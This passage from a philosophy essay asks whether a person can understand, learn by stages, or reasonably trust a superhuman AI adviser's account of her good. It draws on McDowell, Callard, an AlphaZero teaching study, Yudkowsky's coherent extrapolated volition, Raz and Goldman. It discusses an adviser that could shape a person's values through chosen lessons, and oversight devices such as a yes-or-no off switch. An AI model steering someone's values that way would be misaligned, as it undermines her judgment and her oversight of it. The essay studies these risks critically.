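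She can partly judge the teachers' testimony without having taught. She can ask whether the teachers still see what they gave up, whether those who left the profession agree with them, and whether the teachers came to value the work by paying attention to it or merely got used to it. The addict does badly on these questions, but a good teacher may do well. Testimony can therefore support a conclusion if the hearer has some independent way to judge the witnesses. However, it does not enable her to weigh the satisfaction against her friendships in the city for herself, so in that respect Paul is right that something has been lost.

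### Judgment that nobody can write down as rules

Experience might teach a person to judge well without enabling her, or anyone else, to say how she does it. McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that ethical judgment is like this. A kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires. If an action will upset one person but another has a right to it, someone who was merely gentle would give way to the first person's feelings, whereas a kind person can tell that the right matters here. McDowell thinks it quite implausible that anyone could reduce this ability to a set of rules. However subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike even their author as wrong, and not necessarily because he had changed his mind.

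McDowell uses an example of Wittgenstein's to question the common assumption that consistent judgment must follow a formula. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes the series correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. What he wrote up to 1,000 was compatible with his continuing this way, even if he had said all along that he was adding 2 each time. McDowell argues that even in arithmetic, people rely on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, so it would be unfair to call ethical judgment arbitrary for relying on it too.

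People pass on this kind of judgment by showing a learner what to do in a few cases and talking about why. After that, the learner can often handle new cases without help. McDowell thinks it is remarkable but true that this works "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life". Any written version would consist of rough generalisations and examples followed by "and so on", and it would work only for a reader who had understood how to continue from the examples.

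McDowell also gives a reason to distrust lists of weighted considerations. Someone might miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. He cares about friends and enjoys parties, but he goes to his friend because the trouble stands out to him as the fact that matters. McDowell denies that anyone could rank such concerns in advance for every situation. He adds that one consideration sometimes silences another instead of outweighing it. For a brave person facing a danger that courage requires him to face, the risk is no reason at all to run away. Likewise, if Mara's mother were dying, the lower pay might stop counting against the move altogether. The adviser could add an exception for this case and another for the next, but on McDowell's view the list would never be complete.

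McDowell's argument is about virtue, but extending it to a person's good seems reasonable, since Mara also has to recognise which of several concerns matters most in a given situation. The argument does not make principles useless to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* entry describes a cautious version of the idea, on which there may be moral principles but a perfect moral judge would need far more than a grasp of them and the ability to apply them. A summary of Mara's good could contain sound principles and still leave her unable to reach the judgments about particular cases that the full account contains.

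### Whether there must be a pattern to learn

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) starts from the way descriptive facts change people's moral judgments. Someone who hears that an act broke a promise may think it was wrong, then decide it was right on learning that it saved a life, then return to her first opinion on learning that it cost many more lives. The paper argues that people learn words such as "right" from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They could not do this if right acts had nothing in common that anyone could describe without evaluative words, so there must be a pattern that people can learn. The pattern can be complicated, so the argument allows the same fact to count for an act in one case and against it in another.

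McDowell had already answered part of this. He wrote that if it is puzzling that a pupil can go on correctly from a few examples, it is at least as puzzling that the pupil could work out a universal formula from them. Tsu later defends the idea that evaluative concepts have no descriptive shape, arguing in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that the objection from people's competence with moral concepts fails.

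The dispute matters less for Mara's purposes than it might seem, because people can learn a pattern that no one can write down in a usable form. Most people recognise hundreds of faces but could not state the rule they use. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, someone could perhaps codify Mara's good in principle, but the code might be much longer than the account she already cannot follow.

The argument is weaker still for distinctions that no human has learned, because its evidence for a learnable pattern is that people have learned one. Suppose the adviser separates two kinds of tiredness that nobody has ever told apart. If it learned to do so from a finite number of cases, a similar argument suggests that there is a pattern it could learn. But the adviser may have studied millions of working days and may find similarities among them that people do not notice, so this does not show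 whether Mara could learn the distinction from a page of explanation and twenty examples.

McDowell's account gives some reason to think she could not, because he holds that teaching depends on what the teacher and the learner already share. It does not prove this, because he also says that teaching can enrich a person's sense of what is similar to what, and nobody knows how far that can go. One could test how far by giving people labelled examples of a new distinction and checking whether they sorted fresh cases correctly.

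Paul's argument establishes one of the three gaps between Mara and her account, the gap in experience, though testimony may still convey the verdict to her. Sobel and Rosati show that unlimited time might not close that gap, because having some of the experiences could change what the others would be like for her. McDowell makes a good case for the gap in distinctions but leaves open whether training could close it. Velleman's argument establishes none of the three, since Mara might still learn every fact, but it does mean that closing the gap in information would not settle how she should respond. None of these arguments shows that the account is too long to shorten, and how much a shorter version would lose is partly an empirical question.

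## The view that a person can learn to understand the account by stages

The arguments so far have mostly taken Mara as she is when the account arrives, but on the third view she can change. If nobody can reduce the account to what she understands now, the adviser can teach it to her a part at a time until she can follow what was beyond her at the start. Supporters of this view can agree that no one could make the satisfactions of teaching clear to her while she is still a translator, but they think she can reach that understanding in steps and judge each step when she comes to it.

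The difficulty is that Mara does not yet see what is good about the thing she is supposed to be moving towards, so it is unclear why it would be rational for her to take the first step.

### Working to care about something new

The philosopher Agnes Callard addresses this difficulty in her book *Aspiration* (2018). She uses the word for the rational process by which people work to care about something new. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) retells her main example with two students in a music class. Brad wants a good grade and would happily get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she also wants to value music for its own sake, which she does not yet do. She may have to force herself through symphonies, or promise herself chocolate if she listens a little longer. She cannot say, to her own satisfaction, what she expects to get out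 of the class.

Jane's reason for listening is hard to state. If she said she listens because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming a love she does not yet have, but if she mentioned only the grade, she would be giving Brad's reason. Callard argues that Jane acts on a *proleptic reason*, which appeals partly to the person she is now and partly to the person she is trying to become. Thomason (2019), in her *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, quotes the definition, which says that a person can act rationally even if her idea of the good she is after "is not quite on target", provided she knows that it isn't. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, adds that such a person feels the need to improve her grasp of that good. So when a symphony bores Jane, she can suspect that the problem is her listening before she blames the music.

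*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, in which someone changes herself to serve values she already has. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, Callard gave up vegetarianism because refusing their food conflicted with her idea of a good guest, and she knew exactly what she would gain. By contrast, when she began a doctorate in classics, she could have given only a vague reason about a fulfilling life. She began to find out what the subject was worth by translating thousands of pages of it. Shemmer's informed adviser can recommend self-cultivation because it serves an aim the person already has, but Callard argues that nobody could derive proleptic reasons from a person's present desires.

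Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose argument Callard discusses, thought no one could make such a change rationally. A person deciding whether to emigrate or have a child stands between two personalities with different standards, and any answer arbitrarily favours one of them. Mara's adviser faced the same problem when it had to weight the translator's scores against the teacher's. In Thomason's account, Callard replies that the rationality belongs to a long process rather than a single decision. People who are thinking about parenthood watch children, spend time with them and imagine having their own. This gives them some idea of what parenthood involves, though not everything the experience would teach them.

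### A term of Saturday mornings

Suppose the adviser suggests that Mara spend Saturday mornings for one term helping children in the city to read, without asking her to accept that teaching would be good for her. She agrees, partly because she would enjoy the company and partly because she remembers a teacher who seemed to get something from the work, and she would like to understand what it was. By the end of the term she can tell when a child is following a sentence and when he is only saying the words. The account relies on that difference, which she could not have spotted when the term began. The adviser now explains a few considerations that depend on it and proposes a month of classroom work in her home town. Mara can judge this proposal better than she could have a term earlier.

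Teaching in stages helps most with the distinctions Mara lacks and the experiences she has not had. It helps less with the size of the account. If she learned twelve considerations at each stage, twenty stages would cover all 235 that she could not follow, but she would still have to keep them all in mind at once. Grouping them might help, as a practised reader recognises a whole word without reading each letter. Nobody knows whether she could group 245 considerations that affect one another in this way.

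Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but he liked being outdoors and having time to clear his mind. Running became easier, he found things to enjoy in it that he had not noticed before, and eventually he loved it for itself. At every point he had enough ordinary reason to run, and only the balance of reasons changed. If he is right, the main claim of the staged view holds without its technical vocabulary. The two descriptions still give Mara different things to check. If she is trying to get something into view, as Callard thinks, she can check whether she is getting closer to it. But a series of steps that are each rational by ordinary standards could take her somewhere she never aimed to go.

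He also observes that Callard's aspirants all have models to learn from, people who already value the thing in question. Mara can watch experienced teachers, but she has no one to watch if the account distinguishes two kinds of tiredness that no human has ever told apart.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess provides the best evidence that people can learn something from a machine that no person could have shown them. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its internal workings for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

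They treated a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a list of weights, *v*, on the numbers that AlphaZero computes internally about a position. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations from each starting position. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and some worse ones it had explored, then looked for weights that scored the preferred one at least as high at every step. This condition is *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are AlphaZero's internal numbers at the same step of the preferred and the worse continuation. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. Many lists of weights can meet these conditions, so they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size. This choice tends to set most of the weights to zero and leave out irrelevant information.

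The next stage tested whether another program could learn the candidate concepts. For each concept, the researchers looked for a student among earlier versions of AlphaZero, saved during its training, that agreed with the finished program's best move on fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's examples improved far more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder and left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The other 983 were not necessarily impossible for people to learn, because some were already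 familiar and some applied to only one position.

The grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, first solved a set of puzzles built on three or four of these concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to e3, a natural way to develop it. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to e3. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn's advance had not exposed Black's king.

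All four improved: from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

No one told the grandmasters what the concepts were. The method produces no written description, and Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the examples of a concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned from a handful of examples how to apply the concepts to new cases, much as McDowell's learners do. This is close to the test his argument called for, and the result favours the view that training can extend a person's sense of what is similar to what.

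This is still weak evidence. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and they compared each grandmaster only with his or her own earlier score. They describe no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero solutions before the same test, although they made that comparison with the student programs. Seeing the solutions may have primed the players to look for stranger moves. The researchers think that players at this level would be less susceptible to this because they look for unobvious ideas all the time, but they cannot say how much it mattered. The study also covered only one round of lessons, so it did not test whether each round makes the next one possible, as the staged view requires.

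### Why chess is the easier case

Chess players agree on what counts as success, so a grandmaster who distrusts the queen sacrifice can play the position out against a strong opponent and see who wins. Mara has no comparable test of whether a year in the town was good for her. She can check her bank balance, but that doesn't settle the question, and neither does her own satisfaction, according to Sidgwick's argument about regret.

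The study counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched the move that AlphaZero chose. If AlphaZero had been wrong about some of these positions, the grandmasters who learned most from it would have become worse players while their scores went up. The scores are reassuring only because AlphaZero has separately proved its strength by winning games, and an adviser on how to live has no such record.

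The grandmasters also started with many concepts in common with their teacher. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many human chess concepts from the program's internal numbers, even though it had not been trained on human games. The overlap may be smaller in the later stages of a program's processing. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another program of grandmaster strength. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones, which contribute more to its strength. If an account of Mara's good likewise overlapped less with human concepts, a teacher would have less to build on.

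### An endorsement that the teacher produced

The main objection to the staged view is that Mara's endorsement of the account at the end may show only that the teaching worked. By then she has been through twenty stages of lessons, all chosen by the account's author, and she judges the account by standards she acquired from those lessons.

Her endorsement is evidence for the account only to the extent that she would have been less likely to endorse a mistaken one. Suppose she starts out thinking the account is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the adviser's lessons would lead her to endorse a correct account 95 times in 100 and a mistaken one 90 times in 100, her endorsement should raise her confidence only from 50 to about 51 per cent. If she would endorse a mistaken account just 10 times in 100, her endorsement should raise it to about 90 per cent. A more skilful teacher does not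 necessarily make her endorsement better evidence, because the skill may make her more likely to endorse mistaken accounts as well as correct ones.

One reply is that everybody's values come from somewhere. Mara's parents and her home town taught her to value things before she could judge them, and no one concludes that her love of her mother is fake. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that influence alone discredits a value, but it does not address a teacher that could predict where each possible course of lessons would leave her and then choose among them. One course might leave her glad to be a teacher and another glad to have stayed a translator, and she might approve of every lesson in either. She could not then tell from her gladness at the end which life was better for her.

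Callard explains what separates good teaching from manipulation. Schools teach small children on what she calls the parental model, in which adults understand the point of the education and the child does not have to. Students who treat college as a purchase assume that they already know what they want from it. The aspirant, who is between the two, needs a teacher's help, but learning what is good for her is "her own work". A change is someone's own work if she makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons. Callard's best teacher would listen to her answer and then say only "Another sentence", and Callard would find that she had one. The same teacher stopped teaching a book once she knew it too well to be curious about what others had to say about it.

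A superhuman adviser would have trouble meeting that standard, since it might know Mara's next sentence before she did. It also claims to know better than Mara what a good life for her would be, and Callard thinks that making such a claim about her own students would be false and offensive. Callard's theory also doesn't help Mara tell a good course of lessons from a bad one. In the essay, Callard says she is assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better. According to Thomason, Callard goes further in the book and holds that nobody can aspire to something bad, so a would-be gangster is merely ambitious. Mara would then have to know that teaching was good for her before she could be sure she was aspiring to it. Jane is a good student because she doubts her own boredom before she doubts the music, but the same habit would keep her in a bad teacher's class.

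### Going back, rival teachers and approval along the way

The adviser could keep every step reversible. Mara can leave the Saturday class whenever she likes, and she can rent out her flat instead of selling it when she tries the town. People do turn back from such projects, as Callard did when she left classics for philosophy. But Mara can get her flat back more easily than her old way of seeing things, and the lessons will have changed her by the time she decides whether to return. She could go back to translating for six months before deciding, so that her old life might appeal to her again. Even then, she could learn some of the account only by teaching for years, and she could not get those years back.

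Rival teachers would take away the adviser's control over what Mara hears. Callard says that universities surround students with authorities in every subject "but no parental substitutes", and that each professor helps only those who choose to work in that professor's field. Mara could study with a second adviser who would show her what she had missed in translating. If both advisers led her to the same conclusion, the choice of teacher would matter less, though their agreement would count for little if they shared the same mistake. If each persuaded her in turn, she would learn that her agreement depended on the teaching, but not which adviser was right. She also cannot take both courses from the same starting point, because the first will affect how she hears the second.

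Or the adviser could ask for Mara's approval before each stage. This respects her more than asking for a single approval at the end, but small changes add up. Suppose each of the twenty stages reduces the importance she gives to living near her friends by a tenth. No single reduction would alarm her, yet by the end it would have about 12 per cent of its original importance to her. The Mara who started might have refused that outcome if asked. Asking her at the start would help with a change this simple, which the adviser could describe in a sentence, but not with changes that she needs the earlier lessons to understand.

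A stricter version would have Mara explain each change to someone who knew her at the previous stage before she moves on. If she cares less about seeing her friends, she has to say what she has learned that makes this reasonable, and an old friend can tell her if it sounds like a recitation. Her own judgment may not be enough. Thomason points out that someone trying to like yoga can find it hard to tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and that other people may find it just as hard. Hindsight does not always settle the question either. A person who gets up early to exercise may notice one day that she has become a morning person and easily list the advantages, although she never set out to become one.

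Even with these precautions, Mara has to decide at each stage whether the next lesson is worth taking without yet understanding what it would teach her. The earlier lessons give her some reason to continue, but until she reaches the end she is also relying on the adviser.

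## The view that good reasons to rely on the account are enough

The patient who could not understand how his heart pills worked still had good reason to take them, because he had good reason to trust his doctor. Similarly, on the fourth view, Mara does not have to understand the 245 considerations, now or after twenty stages of lessons, as long as she understands why the adviser's account of her good is likely to be right.

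### Distance from what a person would agree to

The boldest version of this view is in Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes what a very powerful AI should do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, which is roughly what he would want if he knew better, is therefore for box B. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should act on what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together, wherever those wishes agree. The proposal concerns humankind, not any one person, and he thinks an AI might predict some shared wishes of a whole population much more reliably than an individual's wishes. But he defines one of his terms for a single person, and it fits Mara's case well.

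*Distance* measures how difficult it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to their present self. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about the box. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find the volition "blankly incomprehensible", which is different from finding it outrageous. Yudkowsky called distance and two companion quantities, *spread* (unpredictability in what someone would want) and *muddle* (self-contradiction), ad hoc and expected to replace them.

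The lower rent is at a short distance from Mara. The signs that a child is following a sentence were at a medium distance until Mara spent a term of Saturdays learning to see them. A consideration that depends on the difference between two kinds of tiredness that no human has ever told apart may be at a long distance.

One reason to act on such a remote account is that acting only on what people can state may be worse. Yudkowsky criticises plans to give an AI ten moral principles, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that followed the ten would trample on everything they left out. If Mara decides by the ten considerations she can follow, she ignores the other 235, which may matter as much or more.

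He would not let one person treat another this way. If Fred has heard the argument for box B and still disagrees, a friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting one another's wishes and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a machine that can grant any wish. Warning Fred that a wish was deadly and then granting it anyway would not help him.

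### Why a warning needs less support than an instruction

Even for a machine, a volition should count for less the more distant it is, and distance should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Steering everyone into a small set of possible futures takes more influence than ruling that set out, so a mistaken instruction usually does more harm than a mistaken warning.

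Suppose the adviser warns Mara, for reasons she cannot follow, not to sell her flat this year. If the warning is wrong, she goes a year without the money from the sale. An instruction to give up her job and teach would harm her far more if it were wrong, so she should ask for better evidence before following it.

But the distinction depends on how many options she has. If she is choosing only between the city and the town, "don't stay in the city" is an instruction to move. A warning can also harm her when it leaves her many options, if it rules out the one she would have loved.

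Before finishing the paper, Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the first version of the AI, where they might make mistakes hard to correct, and into a list of guesses about what would make the resulting world pleasant to live in. The list also included background rules few and clear enough for people to learn. He was willing to let an AI consult a volition that people could not understand, but he wanted them to understand the rules they lived under.

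### A comprehensible reason and a single bit

Yudkowsky could imagine letting a volition that nobody today understands decide the world's future, but only if people had "a comprehensible reason" to allow it. He suggests a possible source for that reason when he imagines consulting programmers whose values he hates. They could not settle between them whether to follow long-distance volitions, so they would let their medium-distance volitions decide. In Mara's case, the Mara who had finished the staged lessons would decide. The present Mara could come to understand her later self's reasons for relying on the account, even if neither could understand all of it. The arrangement is attractive, but unless Mara takes the lessons, she has only the adviser's prediction of what her better-educated self would decide.

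Another, more direct safeguard is a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who could look at the outcome the AI is heading for and answer only yes or no before anyone sets the AI irrevocably in motion. The judge may stop the process but not adjust it ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"), because a judge who could keep asking for changes would end up choosing the outcome. Yudkowsky was not sure the judge would be necessary.

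Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who have built such an AI. If they look at the outcome, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat and override a good result, but if they don't look, they may miss a fault that turns the world into paperclips. A single yes or no from one person is meant to catch such a fault while limiting the temptation to meddle.

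The judge will reject some sound accounts and accept some mistaken ones. An American from 1800 who hated slavery might still recoil from interracial marriage if shown the America of 2000, and Yudkowsky considers it guaranteed that something about a good far future would horrify people today. Suppose the adviser writes accounts for 100 people like Mara, and ten are badly mistaken. Each person looks at the recommended life and accepts or rejects it. If they reject six of the ten mistaken accounts and nine of the ninety sound ones, 85 accounts pass, of which four are mistaken. The risk of following a mistaken account has fallen from 10 per cent to just under 5. But nine of the fifteen rejected accounts were sound, so the check is worth having mainly when accepting a mistaken account would be much worse than rejecting a sound one.

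The judge also has to look at some description of the outcome. If the adviser chooses the description, Mara's one bit may depend on the wording, as her reaction to the eighteen remaining visits to her mother did.

### Doing better by following someone else

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the *normal justification thesis*, is that an authority is legitimate for you if you would comply better with the reasons you already have by following its directives than by acting on your own judgment. On this view, Mara can rely on an account she cannot understand and still live by her own standard. Her mother's age and her friendships give her reasons whether or not she has an adviser, and the adviser earns its authority by helping her act on them.

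Suppose Mara would get 60 of her next 100 decisions right by herself, and the adviser would get 90 right. If she follows the adviser only when she already agrees, she will do what she would have done without it and still get 60 right. To do better, she sometimes has to act against her own judgment. Raz therefore holds that an authority's directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being added to it as one more reason.

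But she should keep some of her own judgment. If a fault led the adviser to recommend that she stop eating, she would need some independent sense of her good to notice the error. She could sensibly defer on considerations she cannot follow and still refuse advice that looks disastrous, which would make her the Last Judge of the account of her good.

Raz adds that his thesis applies only where getting the decision right is more important than making it oneself. Few people insist on choosing their own antibiotics, but many want to choose their own work even if someone else would choose better. A defender of the fourth view can reply that this condition concerns who should decide, and that Mara might believe the account and still make the decision herself. If choosing her own work is part of what makes her life go well, a correct account will already include the value of doing so.

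Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the thesis offers reasons of the wrong kind. If Mara would do better by obeying the adviser, she may be unwise to ignore it, but it is hard to see how this gives the adviser any right to her obedience. That is a serious problem for a theory of government, but the fourth view can concede the point, since it needs only the claim that Mara has good reason to follow the advice. The concession is useful because it means that knowing better does not by itself entitle an adviser to insist.

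Even if the adviser would improve Mara's decisions, she also has to be able to tell that it would. Otherwise, she cannot use the reason the fourth view gives her.

### Reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that she may still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. Mara cannot see why the adviser gives so much weight to one kind of tiredness, but she might know that the adviser has been right about such things before. Her belief would then not be blind, even though it would not be based on understanding the account.

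Goldman asks how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

He thinks that track records may be the best of these. Checking an expert's past answers seems to take expertise that a novice lacks, but he argues that a claim only experts can check may later become one that anyone can check. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to look up and see. Most people cannot say what will repair a broken air conditioner, but they can tell when it is working again. An expert's success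 is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers.

Experts who have proved themselves in this way can vouch for others they have trained or examined, so a novice does not have to check everyone's record.

Mara could start collecting such evidence right away. Suppose the adviser predicts that her headaches will stop within three weeks of her giving up a certain client. She can't assess that prediction when it is made, but she can check it a month later. If fifty specific and surprising predictions like this came true, she would have excellent reason to believe the next one.

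### The credentials problem

It is much less clear that a novice can check an expert's record on questions of value. To confirm the expert's answers to hard moral questions, she would need to know the correct answers already, and then she wouldn't need the expert. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. A novice can eventually check a predicted eclipse by looking at the sky, without relying on astronomy. Nobody can confirm in a similar way that one life was better than another, because comparing them requires a view about what makes a life good.

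In one respect, it is easier to justify relying on an account of one person's good than on a moral theory, because so much of the account is factual. Lonnie was wrong about the milk only because he was wrong about dehydration. If people usually misjudge their own good because they are misinformed, an adviser that forecasts well will usually give good advice.

But a good record of forecasts cannot show that the adviser has weighted the considerations correctly. Imagine two advisers who make identical predictions about Mara's sleep, her income, her mother's health and how often she will see her friends. One gives friendship twice as much weight as the other does, so it advises her to stay, while the other advises her to move. Whichever she chooses, their forecasts will be equally accurate, so their accuracy will give her no reason to prefer either adviser. Even a correct prediction that she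 will be glad she moved would not settle which weighting is correct, given Sidgwick's argument about regret. Her own verdicts on cases she can judge could give her some evidence about the weights, but only to the extent that those verdicts are sound and the harder cases resemble the ones she can judge.

Mara may also be able to examine the theory behind the account. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral experts could not counsel non-experts without knowledge of moral theory. If something similar holds for advice about a person's good, Mara can ask which theory her adviser used. The adviser might say, "I counted only what you would come to enjoy," a short answer that she can fully understand. If she thinks some things are good for her whether or not she enjoys them, she has a reason to doubt the account without reading it. If she accepts the theory,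 she still has to take the adviser's word for how it applies to her.

### Rivals that resemble the adviser

Goldman's other four kinds of evidence involve comparing experts or asking who supports them. Suppose Mara consults a second superhuman adviser, whose makers used much the same methods and data as the first adviser's, and it also tells her to teach.

How much their agreement is worth depends on what the second adviser would have done if the first had been wrong. Let *H* be the claim that moving is good for Mara, *X* the first adviser's endorsement of *H*, and *Y* the second's. Goldman shows that once she has taken *X* into account, *Y* adds support only if

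P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) > P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

The second adviser must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. A guru's thousand slavish followers don't meet this condition, since they agree with him either way.

Suppose Mara is initially 50 per cent confident in *H*, and the first adviser endorses true claims 90 times in 100 and false ones 30 times in 100. Its endorsement raises her confidence to 75 per cent. If the second adviser is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement raises her confidence to 90 per cent. If instead the second adviser agrees with the first 95 times in 100 when the first is right and 85 times in 100 when the first is wrong, its agreement raises her confidence to only 77 per cent.

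Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that dependent opinions are always worthless and thinks the formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement with their guru might count for something if they chose him carefully from among many, since their choice may be evidence that he is good. But two advisers that resemble each other because their makers copied the same methods have not chosen each other in this way.

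The second adviser's agreement would count for more if that adviser had used separate evidence or had checked the first one's reasoning for errors. Somebody could test whether the second adviser finds errors by planting some in a copy of Mara's account. This would work for a false figure about the rent, but to plant a mistaken weight, the tester would have to know which weights were correct, and the credentials problem would return.

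If the advisers disagree, Mara can listen to them argue. She may not be able to judge their premises, but Goldman thinks she can learn from how they answer each other. If one adviser rebuts every point the other makes and is never rebutted, that adviser probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor evidence, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. With superhuman debaters, nearly everything in the performance is poor evidence, because an adviser that can argue either side brilliantly may win whichever side it takes. And if the advisers share a blind spot, neither will raise the objection that would expose it. An argument still helps Mara when it leads to something she can check. If the second adviser says that the town is about to close its school, she can call the school and ask.

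Third parties can assess parts of the account. An accountant can review the considerations about money, and engineers can examine how the makers built and tested the adviser. But no human can assess how all 245 considerations combine, and if another machine does it, Mara has to ask whether that machine would make the same mistakes as the adviser.

Evidence about the adviser's interests helps Mara more, because she can use it without understanding the account at all. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. If an agency that recruits teachers for small towns paid for Mara's adviser, she should trust the adviser less.

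She learns much less from finding no such sponsor. Goldman points out that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect, and similar advisers could easily share one. If they all learned what work is like mainly from what people have written about it, they might all overrate how satisfying teaching is, because teachers write more about their work than warehouse staff do.

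Of the five kinds of evidence, the track record gives Mara most of her positive reason to rely on the adviser, but it supports the forecasts much better than the weights. She could reasonably believe she would sleep better in the town and still have little more than the adviser's word that sleeping better is worth more to her than living near her friends.

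## How much of an account survives compression

On any of the four views, Mara reads something much shorter than the full account, even if it is only a recommendation. Her one-page summary is lossy, like a photograph saved at low quality. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives the smallest error possible at a given length, which depends on how error is measured. For a photograph, the measure might be the average difference in brightness. For Mara's summary, a natural measure is the share of choices on which it and the full account lead to different verdicts. This measure does not capture whether the summary keeps the reasons.

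A related method, the *information bottleneck*, puts the trade-off into one formula. Let *X* be the full details, *Z* the summary and *Y* whatever the reader wants to predict. The best summary maximises

I(*Y*; *Z*) − β I(*X*; *Z*).

The first term is the number of bits the summary carries about *Y*, the second is the number it carries about the details, and β sets how much each bit of detail counts against the summary. "Crimson" carries more bits about a colour than "red", but the extra bits are useful only if the listener needs the distinction. When β is high, the best summary groups details that lead to similar values of *Y*. A short account of Mara's good might treat evenings with her mother and evenings with old friends as one thing if they were about equally good for her. At each level of detail there is a minimum error that even a superhuman adviser cannot get below.

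### What detail costs the reader

We accept some error because detail takes effort to absorb. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tested this on people learning a *reward function*, the rule that scores outcomes for a machine. In one experiment, 51 participants planned a path across a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1, to collect as much value as possible. They saw a simplified map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions.

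Some maps grouped squares of similar value, and others grouped them by something irrelevant, such as horizontal position, which produced vertical strips. Two maps could therefore be equally detailed while one gave a much worse idea of the values. Afterwards participants ranked features of the grid by importance, drew their best path and rated how hard they had worked.

When the values were scattered at random, larger errors in the map went with worse rankings (a correlation of −0.83) and worse paths (−0.68), and more detail went with a heavier workload (0.53). When the values fell smoothly from a peak, error was even more strongly correlated with rankings (−0.97). The correlation between detail and workload could have been chance on that grid, but was clear when the researchers analysed both grids together. In a second experiment, 47 people learned the values of colours. The results for rankings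 were weaker, and there was no reliable link between error and the quality of the paths. Sanneman and colleagues suspect this was partly because the explanation and the task appeared in separate pictures, so participants had to translate between them.

More detail thus seems to take more effort to understand whether or not it is relevant, but it improves understanding only if it bears on the values. A second page about the town's bus routes might tire Mara as much as a second page about her friendships and teach her far less. The experiments were small, though, and the researchers knew the correct values when they drew the maps.

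### Ten components out of 245

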